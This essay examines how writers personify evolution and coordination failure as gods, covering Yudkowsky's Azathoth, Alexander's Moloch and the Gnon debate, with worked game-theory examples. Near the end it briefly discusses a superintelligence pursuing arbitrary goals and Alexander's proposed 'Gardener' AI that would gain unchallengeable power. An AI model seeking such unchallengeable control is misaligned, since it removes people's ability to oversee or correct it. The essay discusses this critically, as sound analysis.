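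The approximation holds only if *s* is small and positive and the population is large. A LessWrong reader noticed that it gives a probability of 18 for a mutation whose bearers have ten times as many children (*s* = 9). Another reader supplied a better formula, (1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−4*Ns*)), which reduces to about 2*s* under those conditions. As *s* approaches zero, this formula approaches 1/(2*N*), so in a population of 100,000 elephants, a mutation that only makes death in old age painless has one chance in 200,000 of spreading to all of them.

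Adaptations with several parts are even harder to evolve. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. If 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, B's chance rises to 10%. So A normally has to spread first, which may take a thousand generations, before B can start to spread. A human programmer can write a hundred parts that depend on each other in an afternoon.

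This comparison makes evolution look slower than it is. The formula gives the time in generations for one mutation to spread, but many can spread at once, and generations can be short. In a human population of a million, a 1% advantage would take about 69,000 years to spread, at 25 years per generation. In a population of a billion bacteria that divide every half hour, a 3% advantage would take 1,382 generations, or about 29 days.

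### Predators that were supposed to hold back

Professional biologists have made the mistake that Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), he writes that before 1966 Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others expected predators to restrain their breeding to avoid running out of prey. But a fox that raises fewer cubs leaves more rabbits for all foxes, including the cubs of those that show no restraint. Genes for restraint therefore become less common within any group.

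The biologists replied that unrestrained groups would starve and restrained ones would colonise their territory. This can happen, but only under narrow conditions. Yudkowsky states the requirement as *C*/*B* < *F*ST, where *C* is the fitness a fox loses through restraint, *B* is the fitness its neighbours gain and *F*ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If the neighbours gain ten times what the fox loses, for example, their relatedness has to be above 0.1. He also describes a simulation in which altruists lose 3% of their fitness, all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. With 25 animals in a group, altruists and selfish animals coexist. With 50 in a group, or a fitness loss of 6%, the altruists disappear.

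Biologists also found that predators did not restrain themselves, though Yudkowsky admits he has forgotten which species the argument was about. He then discusses an experiment that the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976. Wade kept separate populations of flour beetles and bred from the smallest populations in one treatment and from the largest in another. The populations changed substantially within a few generations, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026).

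As Yudkowsky tells it, the adult beetles in the small populations adapted to "cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae" rather than breed less. He considers this obvious in retrospect. In his view, the earlier biologists missed such possibilities because they started from the harmonious outcome they wanted and then looked for a mechanism to produce it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about Yudkowsky's distrust of nature, looked for this result in the paper and couldn't find it. In the paper's table of averages, adults from the small-population treatment ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as beetles from the large-population treatment. He also found nothing specifically about female larvae.

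The text of Wade's paper explains part of the discrepancy. On average, the beetles he had selected for small populations equalled or exceeded the controls on every measured trait that should increase numbers, yet their populations had far fewer adults. Wade had not expected this. His explanation was that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". The averages had hidden the differences between populations. When he looked at each one separately, he found that in some the beetles ate more of their young than the controls did, while in others they took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs.

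Cannibalism did increase in some populations, and Yudkowsky is right that someone hoping for harmony would probably not have predicted it. But it was one result among several, and the claim about female larvae seems to be a mistake. In some of Wade's populations the beetles also laid fewer eggs, which is at least close to the restrained breeding that Yudkowsky said "of course" this kind of selection would not favour. Those beetles may have been less fertile rather than restrained, but selection for small populations would favour low fertility whatever its cause.

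This is also a problem for the figure of Azathoth. Imagining evolution as a monstrous idiot may lead people to expect the ugly outcome, just as imagining it as a kindly spirit leads them to expect the pretty one. What evolves depends on what is selected. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* recounts that in the 1990s, the animal scientist William Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage and got aggressive birds, whose cages produced fewer eggs in total. When he bred from the most productive cages instead, he got docile birds. Indiana University reports that by the sixth generation, deaths from pecking had fallen from 68% to under 9%, and egg production had more than doubled.

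None of this shows that self-restraining foxes would evolve. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), César Marín, Wade and colleagues found 280 studies that measured selection at more than one level, such as individuals and groups. They included studies in which selection on individuals mattered more, so the total doesn't show that group selection is usually stronger. Yudkowsky had accepted that some group selection occurs, and doubted only that it was strong enough to overcome selection on individuals in cases like the foxes.

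### One name for many evolutions

Yudkowsky explains the conflict between foxes and rabbits by saying that there are as many evolutions as breeding populations. The name of a single god at the centre of everything is an odd choice for that. The quarrelling gods from earlier in the essay would fit better, if they were mindless too. In *Evolutions Are Stupid* he mostly makes the point by using the plural "evolutions", which is harder to misunderstand and needs no god. He explains there that fox evolution can't learn from snake evolution how to build venomous fangs.

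Azathoth does avoid one difficulty with Mother Nature. Okasha objected to treating selection as an agent because it doesn't reliably pursue any goal, and Azathoth, at least in this first essay, has none. But Yudkowsky does not keep him entirely mindless. He writes that selection is "Like water flowing downhill, and equally benevolent", yet ends by saying that he likes "having a Creator I can outwit". People who work out where water will go and build a dam have not outwitted an opponent, and neither have people who use contraception to separate sex from its usual result.

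The word is mostly harmless, like the electrician's remark that lightning can be tricked, but it could mislead someone who took it to mean the contest was over. An antibiotic that kills most of the bacteria leaves the resistant ones with less competition, so the treatment changes what selection favours. A doctor who thought the drug had defeated a mindless opponent might be slow to look for resistance.

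Some of the essay's readers objected to its use of a god. One asked "why bring up that god stuff at the end?", and pointed out that religious people had already seized on Einstein's and Hawking's metaphorical uses of the word. For this reader, evolution was just what happens when replicators compete. Another rejected the description of evolution as bodiless, arguing that it is a chemical process that has occurred in physical things since life began. Others objected more to the portrayal of evolution as an idiot, and one called it egocentric to describe evolution as unintelligent when it had produced such complex creatures. One reader praised the essay as the first plausible defence of polytheism they had ever read, and another, who signed himself high priest of a Cthulhu cult, especially liked the part about Azathoth.

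A few comments can't show how most people understood the essay, but the objection to the god has some force. Running water already illustrates a process that is neither kind nor far-sighted, and it can carve canyons that look designed. But it doesn't convey as well that evolution can make something as intricate as an eye. Azathoth presents evolution as a maker, and his description rules out the most tempting false beliefs about a maker, namely that he has a plan for us or bears us ill will. It doesn't rule out the belief that there is only one of him, and it encourages people to underestimate him.

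### The god acquires an obsession

Later that month, Yudkowsky used the figure again in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) to explain why people don't want what selection favours. Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives who share them. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and people have no instinctive horror of condoms. A competent engineer who cared only about fitness would have built creatures who also cared only about fitness. They would eat because food helps them reproduce, give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing, and never bother having sex with birth control.

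Yudkowsky argues that reward evolved before reasoning. An animal that can't think ahead to winter can still enjoy fatty food, and animals that enjoyed it were more likely to live until spring and breed. Selection therefore produced brains that found food, sex, alliances and much else rewarding. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked, which required a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing all those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have meant redesigning many parts at once, which was also the obstacle to turning the retina round. People ended up with what he calls "a thousand shards of desire". Many of these, such as a liking for chocolate or for Bach on a CD, no longer have much to do with reproduction.

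The two essays describe the god differently. In *An Alien God* he burbles and wants nothing. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he has a "monomaniacal focus" on fitness, though he is also "not a unitary purpose, but a many-splintered attention". Yudkowsky reconciles the two phrases by saying that within each species the god cares only about fitness. This is still too simple, because the *t* haplotype spreads among house mice at the expense of their other genes.

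Describing evolution as obsessed is still useful to the argument because it treats evolution as an as-if agent, a process whose course matches what an agent with a certain goal would bring about, though no such agent exists. People's failure to share evolution's goal seems puzzling only when we treat evolution this way. The puzzle goes away once we see where the comparison fails, because an agent that wanted fitness and could plan ahead would not have relied on a taste for fat.

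Yudkowsky sees no reason for people to adopt evolution's goal now that they know about it. Evolution gave them their taste for novelty and beauty, but he doesn't think this origin counts against the taste. He thinks that after another billion years of natural selection, people might care only about leaving descendants, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, who stayed biological for too long. He writes that this would happen only "if intelligence were foolish enough to allow the idiot god continued reign".

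## Moloch, the god who stands for coordination failure

Moloch stands for coordination failure, which works mostly through people's choices, unlike the evolution of genes that Azathoth stands for. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave Moloch this role in July 2014 in a long essay, "Meditations on Moloch", using a name that was already well over two thousand years old.

### From Leviticus to "Howl"

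The word "Moloch" occurs eight times in the Hebrew Bible. Five of these are in Leviticus, which forbids the Israelites to give their children to Moloch. Readers long took him for a Canaanite god who received child sacrifices. In 1935 the scholar Otto Eissfeldt proposed that the word meant a kind of sacrifice, not a god. Inscriptions in Punic, the language of Carthage, use the same consonants, *mlk*, for a kind of sacrifice, together with words for the victim, such as "lamb" or "human being". On this reading, the Hebrew phrase that translators render as "to Moloch" means "as a *molk* offering".

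Eissfeldt argued that "Moloch" was the name of a kind of offering, which readers later mistook for the name of a god who demanded it. John Day and George Heider objected in the 1980s that Leviticus condemns "whoring after" Moloch, which sounds like the worship of a god. Francesca Stavrakopoulou replied that the phrase could also apply to a kind of offering. A growing number of scholars side with Eissfeldt, though the question is still open.

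The image of Moloch as a bull-headed idol with its arms stretched over a fire is medieval and owes more to stories about Carthage than to the Bible. By the nineteenth century, writers were using the name for anything that consumed lives, such as war or the modern city. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero sees Moloch's face in a huge machine, with chained workers going into the fire in its mouth.

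Alexander took his Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". According to the encyclopedia article *Howl (poem)*, Ginsberg had a peyote vision one evening in October 1954 and saw the front of a San Francisco hotel as the face of a child-eating demon. His notes became the basis for the poem's second part. Liberman's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) counts 39 occurrences of the word "Moloch" in that part. Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg* reports that Ginsberg said in his annotations that he took the word from Lang's film. That article interprets his Moloch as capitalism as a whole, including its armies and industry.

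### Who keeps the system going?

Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of what Ginsberg meant by Moloch, but he thinks it doesn't quite fit. He reads Moloch as the answer to the question "What does it?", which asks why there are prisons, smokestacks and asylums when the earth could be fair and everyone could be glad and wise. He credits the question to a work by C. S. Lewis called *Hierarchy of Philosophers*, but Liberman could find no such work. An archived copy of Alexander's link led to a list of philosophers' answers to shorter and shorter questions, so Liberman thinks the attribution was a joke.

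Alexander recalls a scene in the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion, in which a man complains to the goddess that people everywhere are hurting each other. She asks what is wrong with that, if it's what they want to do. He says nobody wants it and everybody hates it. She answers, "Oh. Well, then stop."

To explain why people might be unable to stop, Alexander takes up a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a dystopia with no dictator. The example is a country with two rules. The first is that everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, everyone else must unite to kill that person. Anyone who stops the shocks, or spares a neighbour who stops, therefore expects to be killed, so all the citizens enforce the rules even though they all hate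 them.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, offers a way out. Somebody tells their relatives at dinner that the system is nonsense. The relatives are supposed to kill the speaker, but they agree, and families don't expect their members to kill each other. They drop the rules among themselves, then talk to friends one at a time, until hardly anyone is left to enforce the rules. Alexander didn't mention families, and the reply acknowledges that they are an addition. Nobody in the country gains from the shocks, so the rules last only as long as people expect each other to enforce them, and private conversation can change that expectation. Talking does less in many of Alexander's other examples, where people gain by contributing to an outcome even when they know everybody hates it.

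### Fourteen traps

Alexander concedes that the shock country is contrived, then gives fourteen cases he considers more realistic. He calls them multipolar traps, situations in which each competitor must give up something it values or lose to those who do.

| Trap | What the competitors are after | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A shorter sentence | The benefit of joint silence |
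| Dollar auction | A dollar bill | Several dollars |
| Fish farms | Profit | A clean lake |
| Malthusian trap | Surviving offspring | Art and leisure |
| Capitalism | Lower prices than their rivals' | Good wages and conditions |
| Two-income trap | A house near a good school | Time at home, financial security |
| Agriculture | Strength against other peoples | Possibly a more enjoyable life |
| Arms races | Safety from invasion | Money for health and education |
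| Cancer | More copies of a cell | The body the cells live in |
| Race to the bottom | Businesses that might move in | Taxes and regulations |
| Education | Good jobs and good recruits | Years spent on degrees of little use |
| Science | Striking results | Reliable methods |
| Corporate welfare | Campaign donations | About $100 billion a year of public money |
| Congress | Votes at home | The good of the country |

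In all fourteen cases, people competing for one thing can sacrifice another to get more of it. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead until everyone has made it. Their relative positions are then about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. In the first ten cases, the competition is intense enough to eliminate anyone who refuses. In the last four, something else, usually social stigma, keeps the competition from going that far, so life remains tolerable but the waste continues.

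The dollar auction works because the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Someone who has bid 95 cents and hears a rival bid a dollar will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. The rival then has the same reason to go on, and the price can climb to ten dollars. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that one person could spoil the trick by explaining it to the others.

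Understanding the Malthusian trap would not save the rats in Alexander's version of it. The first rats on a rich island live at ease and make art. Once there are ten thousand of them, food runs short, and a sect that gives up art to spend more time finding food loses slightly fewer of its young. After enough generations no rat makes art. No rat has to decide this, because selection removes the artists however devoted they are, much as it removed the green beetles. The prisoners' trap does depend on the prisoners' decisions, and *Meditations on Mot* uses a second god to question whether one name should cover such different problems.

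The sweatshop owner is a more doubtful case. Alexander imagines one who would like to pay his workers more but can't, because cheaper rivals would drive him out of business. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that real owners don't seem to care much about their workers. If so, low wages are what the owners prefer, not a failure of coordination. One test is whether an owner would welcome a law that raised wages at his own firm and all its rivals. An owner who would lobby against that law is not in the trap Alexander describes. Alexander allows that capitalists are sometimes just greedy, but he also writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter", which wrongly excuses owners who would oppose the law.

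Science is one of the milder coordination traps. A researcher who adopts stricter statistics when others don't will have fewer striking results to publish, and a journal that prints negative findings when its rivals don't will look dull beside them. But individual scientists can praise colleagues whose methods are a little stricter than average and criticise those whose methods are laxer. They give up little by doing this, and if enough of them do it, average standards will rise.

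### A river and a city

Alexander's clearest account of how such systems arise is an analogy with rivers that doesn't mention a god. He writes that we can predict a society's institutions by assuming that people follow incentives, just as we can predict where a river will run through dry land by assuming that water flows downhill. Institutions aren't shaped to produce prosperity or justice, any more than rivers are shaped to be beautiful or navigable. People can change incentives, as they can dig canals, but only when they have an incentive to do so.

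He then writes that he "saw Moloch" in Las Vegas. Standing on a tall building at night, he thought it was glorious that people could create such a city and shameful that they did. He couldn't think of a philosophy that would endorse indoor copies of Venice and Rome in the middle of a desert. He attributes the casinos to a quirk in how brains respond to bets that lose slightly on average, to uneven regulation, and to Schelling points, which are choices people converge on because they expect others to make them. A planner who knew about the quirk might have taught people to beware of it, but people inside the system built casinos and got richer than those who didn't.

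Las Vegas is a weaker example than most of the fourteen. The casino owners surely wouldn't want a different outcome, and many of their guests might not either, so it is hard to call the city a coordination failure. Nobody planned it as a whole, but that is also true of cities that people love. Here Moloch seems to stand for any unplanned result that Alexander finds wasteful.

### What holds the traps back

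If these traps always took full effect, nearly everyone would be living at subsistence. Alexander gives four reasons this hasn't happened, and thinks technology will weaken all of them.

Sometimes there is more than enough for everyone. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks people now live in such a period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that couples in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, whereas animals on a carcass multiply. Alexander considers whether the Quiverfull movement, whose Christian members aim for very large families, might reverse this. By the movement's own calculation, if its couples had eight children and other couples had two, it could grow from 2% of the population to half in three generations.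 But he notes that about 80% of very religious children leave the church. At that rate, an average of only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would remain believers, too few to replace their two parents, so the movement would shrink.

Physical limits help too. A slave owner who cut costs by giving his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. Alexander expects technology to remove limits like this one. Stimulants can replace some sleep, and minds that run on computers could copy themselves without a nine-month pregnancy.

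Many competitions also reward those who give people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to please its American customers and attract Ethiopian workers, however ruthless its rivals are. But this protects customers and workers only while the plantation needs them and they can tell what it is doing. If it finds a pesticide that raises the yield but secretly makes customers ill, it has a reason to use it. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, wages fall. If a robot can pick the coffee, the workers lose their jobs. A rare bird that nests on the land never had this protection, because the plantation doesn't need it as a customer or a worker.

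That leaves coordination, which Alexander considers the only good reason of the four. Coordination requires an agreement and some way to enforce it. Governments have both, and so do students who shun cheats. But the people who run such institutions also compete, for votes, jobs and status. Alexander sees some merit in the argument for monarchy, since a king has already won every competition and can rearrange everyone else's incentives. He adds that this risks a ruler like Stalin, and calls the choice between tyranny and traps a hard problem. He also overstates the king's security, because real monarchs have to compete for the loyalty of the generals and officials they depend on, who may prefer someone else.

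Technology could make coordination easier, but Alexander thinks it will do more to create new traps. He sees two likely endings. In one, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) pursues some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else. In the other, which comes from Hanson, computer copies of human minds compete until they have edited out whatever doesn't help them win. Later in the essay, Alexander introduces the gods Gnon and Elua and calls for killing Moloch.

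### A demon who isn't there

Alexander acknowledges that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything". He still finds Moloch a powerful answer because imagining a demon in charge "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

He doesn't explain how this is supposed to happen, but one can reconstruct it. Suppose someone hears that a demon is behind arms races. They would probably expect the demon to give orders, enjoy the results and stop if defeated or appeased. When they look for any of this, they find only governments that each build missiles because the others have them. People who are simply told that nobody is in charge may agree without noticing how strongly they had expected somebody to be. Imagining a demon first makes people form that expectation, so they notice when it fails.

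The defence therefore works only for readers who compare Moloch with the fourteen traps. Someone who knows him only from remarks that he has ruined dating or journalism cannot make that comparison.

Readers can also miss the contrast when a writer makes the god a player in the game. Brown (2024), in *Who is Moloch?*, presents him as a tyrant who demands children and threatens far worse if he doesn't get them. Each victim's best strategy is to yield, which keeps the monster alive. This is a valid game, but killing the tyrant would end it, and an arms race has no such player. Brown's other example, an airport baggage conveyor, is much better. Travellers crowd round it, each hoping to get away sooner, and as a result everyone waits longer. Brown argues that personifying such a problem helps people examine it and find a way out, like stepping back from the conveyor. Here, though, people can see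 the way out without the personification, and a yellow line on the floor would help them more.

Alexander sometimes mixes the two sides of the contrast. Near the end of part IV, he calls competition and optimization "blind idiotic processes" and, in the same sentence, says that "they fully intend to deny us even one lousy galaxy". A reader who has followed him that far will probably see that he is joking. But a blind process can't intend anything, and someone who remembered only the second half of the sentence would think of competition and optimization as an enemy.

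*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* shows that the figure can also work as he hoped. Despite its title, it uses Moloch throughout as a name for bad incentives, and it examines the traps to see whether people's incentives are as bad as Alexander says.

### A thousand fish farms

Alexander had first told the fish farm story in a critique of libertarianism, later republished as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste for $300 a month. Every farm installs one and earns $700 a month.

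A farmer called Steve switches his filter off. He now earns $999 and the others earn $699, so they begin to copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everyone used a filter. He gets every farmer except Mike to sign a Filter Pact, but Mike then earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact starts to break down. Dividing the lake into private parcels wouldn't help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't use a filter.

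The general rule is easy to write down. If *k* of the farms run no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. All the farms together earn

*k*(1,000 − *k*) + (1,000 − *k*)(700 − *k*) = 700,000 − 700*k*

| Farms with no filter running | Each of these earns | Each farm with a filter earns | All farms together earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
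| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farm that switches off its filter raises its profit from 700 − *k* dollars to 1,000 − (*k* + 1) dollars, where *k* is the number of other farms already running without filters. It gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so total profit falls by $700.

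Steve could have written a better pact that took effect only if every farm signed. Mike would then earn $700 by signing and nothing by refusing, because the lake would stay filthy. He would have no reason to hold out, but after signing he could still gain $299 by secretly turning off his filter. The farmers need a penalty larger than $299, which the king provides.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are 100% selfish, and that lowering this to 95% would change a great deal. It wouldn't stop the pollution on this lake. Suppose each farmer counts a dollar lost by someone else as 5 cents of his own. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the others $999, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off. He would leave it on only if he counted each of their dollars as at least about 30 cents. Or suppose that 5% of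 the farmers always use filters and the rest are selfish. Then 950 farms pollute, and the 50 farmers who use filters each lose $250 a month.

The reply's other argument, that most real dilemmas are repeated, is stronger. A farmer who cheats for a month gains $299. If all the others then switch off for good, he loses $700 every month after that. The threat would deter him if he believed it. But his cheating costs each of the others only a dollar, and to punish him they would have to ruin the lake for themselves. *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* cites the northern cod fishery off Canada as evidence that people often fail to cooperate even when they can foresee the result. Fishermen worried about a collapse, but none wanted to catch less while competitors caught the fish they left, and the fishery collapsed.

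### What the lake seems to want

Alexander's analysis ends with the king, but his numbers can also be used to check whether the farms behave as if a single agent were directing them.

In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described games that have a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever a player makes a move that benefits them. On the lake, that quantity is 299*k*. A farm that switches its filter off gains $299 and raises *k* by one, and a farm that switches its filter on does the reverse. The farms therefore move as if one agent controlled all thousand switches and wanted as many filters off as possible. Treating the lake as an agent with that desire, as Dennett's intentional stance suggests, correctly predicts what the farms do.

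This as-if agent resembles a demon because what he wants leaves every farm with nothing, but he doesn't want the harm itself. We can see this by changing the price of a filter. If a filter costs *c* dollars, a farm that switches its filter off saves *c* dollars but loses $1 because its waste harms its own fish, so the potential function becomes (*c* − 1)*k*. At a price of 50 cents, this is −0.5*k*, which is highest when *k* is zero. Farmers who follow the same selfish rule as before now switch their filters on and the lake becomes clean, whereas a demon who wanted to ruin the farms would keep the filters off at any price.

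We can also say what the agent does want. Apart from a constant that makes no difference to anyone's choice, the potential function and total profit are

potential = −*c*(1,000 − *k*) − *k*

total profit = 1,000,000 − *c*(1,000 − *k*) − 1,000*k*

Both subtract the full cost of the filters. They differ in the last term, where the potential function includes only $1 of the $1,000 of damage each polluting farm does. The as-if agent therefore ignores 99.9% of the damage. When a filter costs between $1 and $1,000, the agent makes the wrong choice for the farmers as a group. When it costs less than $1, the agent still weighs it against only $1 of damage, but the resulting choice is right for the group.

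The bookkeeper adds little predictive power for this lake, since anyone who knows that switching off a filter pays $299 can already predict that the filters will go off. He is more useful for correcting the image of a demon. Nobody can appeal to him or defeat him, but a $300 fine for running without a filter makes him want a clean lake by changing 299*k* to −*k*.

### When there is nobody to blame, even as a fiction

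Some games don't have a potential function. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one to the second if they differ. Suppose both coins show heads. The second player gains by switching to tails, and the first then gains by doing the same. The second now gains by switching back to heads, and the first gains by following. The coins are back where they started, so a potential function would have to rise four times and end at its original value, which is impossible.

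A theorem in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm 2009) gives a general test for whether a game has a potential function. The theorem splits the game into smaller component games, each with its own set of active players, whose choices affect the payoffs. The game has a potential function only if all the active players in each component have identical payoffs. The lake passes because switching off is worth $299 to a farm regardless of what the others do. Each component that matters therefore has just one active player, and adding up all thousand gives 299*k* plus a constant. Matching pennies fails because both players are active in the same component, and whatever one gains the other loses.

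No single agent with a fixed ranking of the four outcomes could be behind the play in matching pennies. Each player can be understood as wanting pennies, but the two together don't act as if they wanted anything. Fashion can work the same way when some people want to dress like the leaders and the leaders want to dress like nobody else. A god invented to explain the changing fashions would need preferences that kept changing too.

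## Gnon, Elua and the call to kill the god

Giving a process the name of a god lets writers talk about worshipping it, bargaining with it or going to war with it. In parts V to VIII of "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander argues with three writers about how people should treat a god called Gnon. Nick Land and the blogger Hurlock wanted people to submit to Gnon, while the blogger Warg Franklin wanted to harness him. Alexander, who thinks Gnon is Moloch under another name, wants to kill him.

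### A god to obey

Land is a British philosopher and a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement that opposes democracy and egalitarianism. The name Gnon comes from the initials of "Nature or Nature's God", read backwards. Alexander gives the phrase as "Nature and Nature's God" and jokes that the A has turned into an O, but the correct phrase already has the O. The "or" leaves open whether a God exists behind nature, so a Christian and an atheist can agree that Gnon ruins a town that eats its seed corn.

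According to Alexander, Land thinks that modern societies defy Gnon by supporting people who couldn't survive alone and letting their culture decay, and that Gnon punishes them with decline. Land compares Gnon to the gods in Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Gods of the Copybook Headings", who stand for proverbs that schoolchildren used to copy out, such as "If you don't work, you die."

The proverbs are often good advice, but attributing them to a god implies that nature judges people for disobeying. Nobody can disobey gravity, and a man who steps off a roof falls whatever his intentions. A fair judge would also spare the obedient, which nature doesn't do. The dinosaurs had survived natural selection for well over a hundred million years when the asteroid hit. Alexander similarly notes that people who do work also die.

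Land's argument for obedience goes further than the proverbs. He accepts the label "Social Darwinist" and writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He means that selection produced eyes, brains and everything else complex by killing nearly all the alternatives. He concludes that any society that shelters its members from selection will lose what selection built.

But selection preserves only what helps organisms leave offspring, and it often destroys complicated things. The ancestors of tapeworms had guts, but tapeworms lost them because a worm that lives in another animal's intestine can absorb digested food through its skin. Carlsmith, the philosopher who checked Yudkowsky's claim about the beetles, also objects on moral grounds that anyone who worships strength wherever it leads must accept the winner's prison camps, or a winner that is only a spreading mass of self-copying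 machines. He adds that if physics is the real god, it "needs literally zero of your help".

Alexander thinks Land goes wrong by not accepting the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If this is true, the most intelligent competitor might win and care about nothing that people value. Land knew the thesis but rejected it. He argues that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating useful ones, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to value intelligence itself. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing it means trusting something above intelligence, which he considers self-defeating. A LessWrong reader replied that Gandhi has options besides taking or refusing this pill, since he could look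 for a safer way to become more intelligent or first work out what preserving his values would mean.

### A wall around the garden

In "Capturing Gnon", Franklin's "Four Horsemen of Gnon" are capitalism, war, evolution and memetics, by which he means competition between ideas to spread. He thinks these forces have served people well but could start to harm them. He wants people to control all four, with a "rational theocracy" to govern ideas and a conservative patriarchy to govern families.

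Hurlock thought this was naive. He replied that institutions grow out of people's dealings with each other without anyone designing them, so nobody can hope to control them, and that people become free only by submitting. His account of how institutions arise is an invisible-hand explanation of the kind Nozick described, and it is often true. But we can't infer from it whether to keep the result. The residents of Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods, for example, might well prefer to live in mixed ones.

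Alexander replies to Hurlock that the gifts of a blind process are accidents, and that its next step may "just as happily destroy you". If patriarchy helped a society win wars, for instance, that would not show that patriarchy was good for the women there. He also says there is no spontaneous order, which goes too far, since he explains earlier in the essay how competing coffee plantations come to please their customers without any planner.

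He admires Franklin's proposal but doesn't think it could last. A country might control its markets and shut out dangerous ideas, but its neighbours wouldn't, and eventually their armies, diseases or cheaper goods would get in.

Whether he is right depends on what the neighbours do with their advantage. Suppose a walled garden and its rival start out equally rich. The garden spends some of its income on things that don't help it compete, so it grows by 2% a year and the rival by 3%. After a century, the garden is about seven times as rich as it was, and the rival about nineteen times. The garden is safe for about 113 years if it needs at least a third of the rival's wealth to defend itself, and for about 236 years if it needs only a tenth.

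This partly supports Alexander, because a better wall protects the garden for surprisingly little extra time against a rival that always grows faster. But the garden never gets poorer, and it falls only if the rival attacks and the garden has gone more than a century without finding allies, making a treaty or matching the rival's growth.

### From an enemy to a champion

Alexander's own solution is to put the whole universe inside the garden. He argues for it partly by reasoning about competition and partly by describing an enemy.

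In part IV, Alexander considers Bostrom's suggestion that people willing to give up the universe to some "higher good" could keep one galaxy for humans. He answers that Moloch can't agree even to that, since rats that overrun an island don't leave a corner of it for artists. He is right that nobody is there to make such an agreement, but his joke that competition and optimization "fully intend" to deny us the galaxy implies that someone is there and refuses.

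In part VII, Alexander writes that the rulers of the universe "want us dead, and with us everything we value". He wants to defeat them and take their place. He says the only way to stop competition from eroding human values is to install a Gardener over the whole universe. A superintelligence could be that Gardener, because it might get so far ahead that nobody could ever challenge it. If it shared human values, it could "kill Moloch dead".

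Dawkins said that he could always translate his talk of selfish genes back into respectable terms. We can try the same with Alexander's gods:

| Alexander's wording | The same thought without a god |
|---|---|
| The rulers of the universe "want us dead" | Competition preserves people only while that helps someone to compete |
| "that plan" | The result if nobody restrains the competition |
| "defeating them" | Changing what competitors gain and lose |
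| "Only another god can kill Moloch" | Only something stronger than all the competitors can change the rules |

Most of the argument still holds when restated without the gods, which is the best defence of the essay. Alexander is plainly having fun. He opens with a mock warning about visions and hallucinations, and he has already said that nobody literally believes in the demon. A single coordinator can also end this kind of trap. In his example, a mob boss threatens to shoot any prisoner who betrays his partner, so both prisoners stay silent.

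But competition removes the things people value only when they put their owners at a disadvantage, whereas an enemy would destroy them because people value them. Alexander lists art, science, love, philosophy and consciousness, "the entire bundle", as things the rulers want to destroy. Science doesn't belong on the list, since countries in an arms race pay for it. Whether love is a handicap and whether consciousness is one are separate questions, and picturing competition as an enemy makes them easy to skip.

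The mob boss example also shows that game theory is little help in deciding who should be in charge. The boss could use the same threat to make both prisoners confess to a murder he committed himself. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would also end every trap. Alexander requires the Gardener to share human values, but nothing in his account of traps makes this likely. Humans also don't all want the same things. Everyone can welcome a ruler who ends a coordination failure, but when one group wants a forest and another wants a mine, the ruler has to choose between them.

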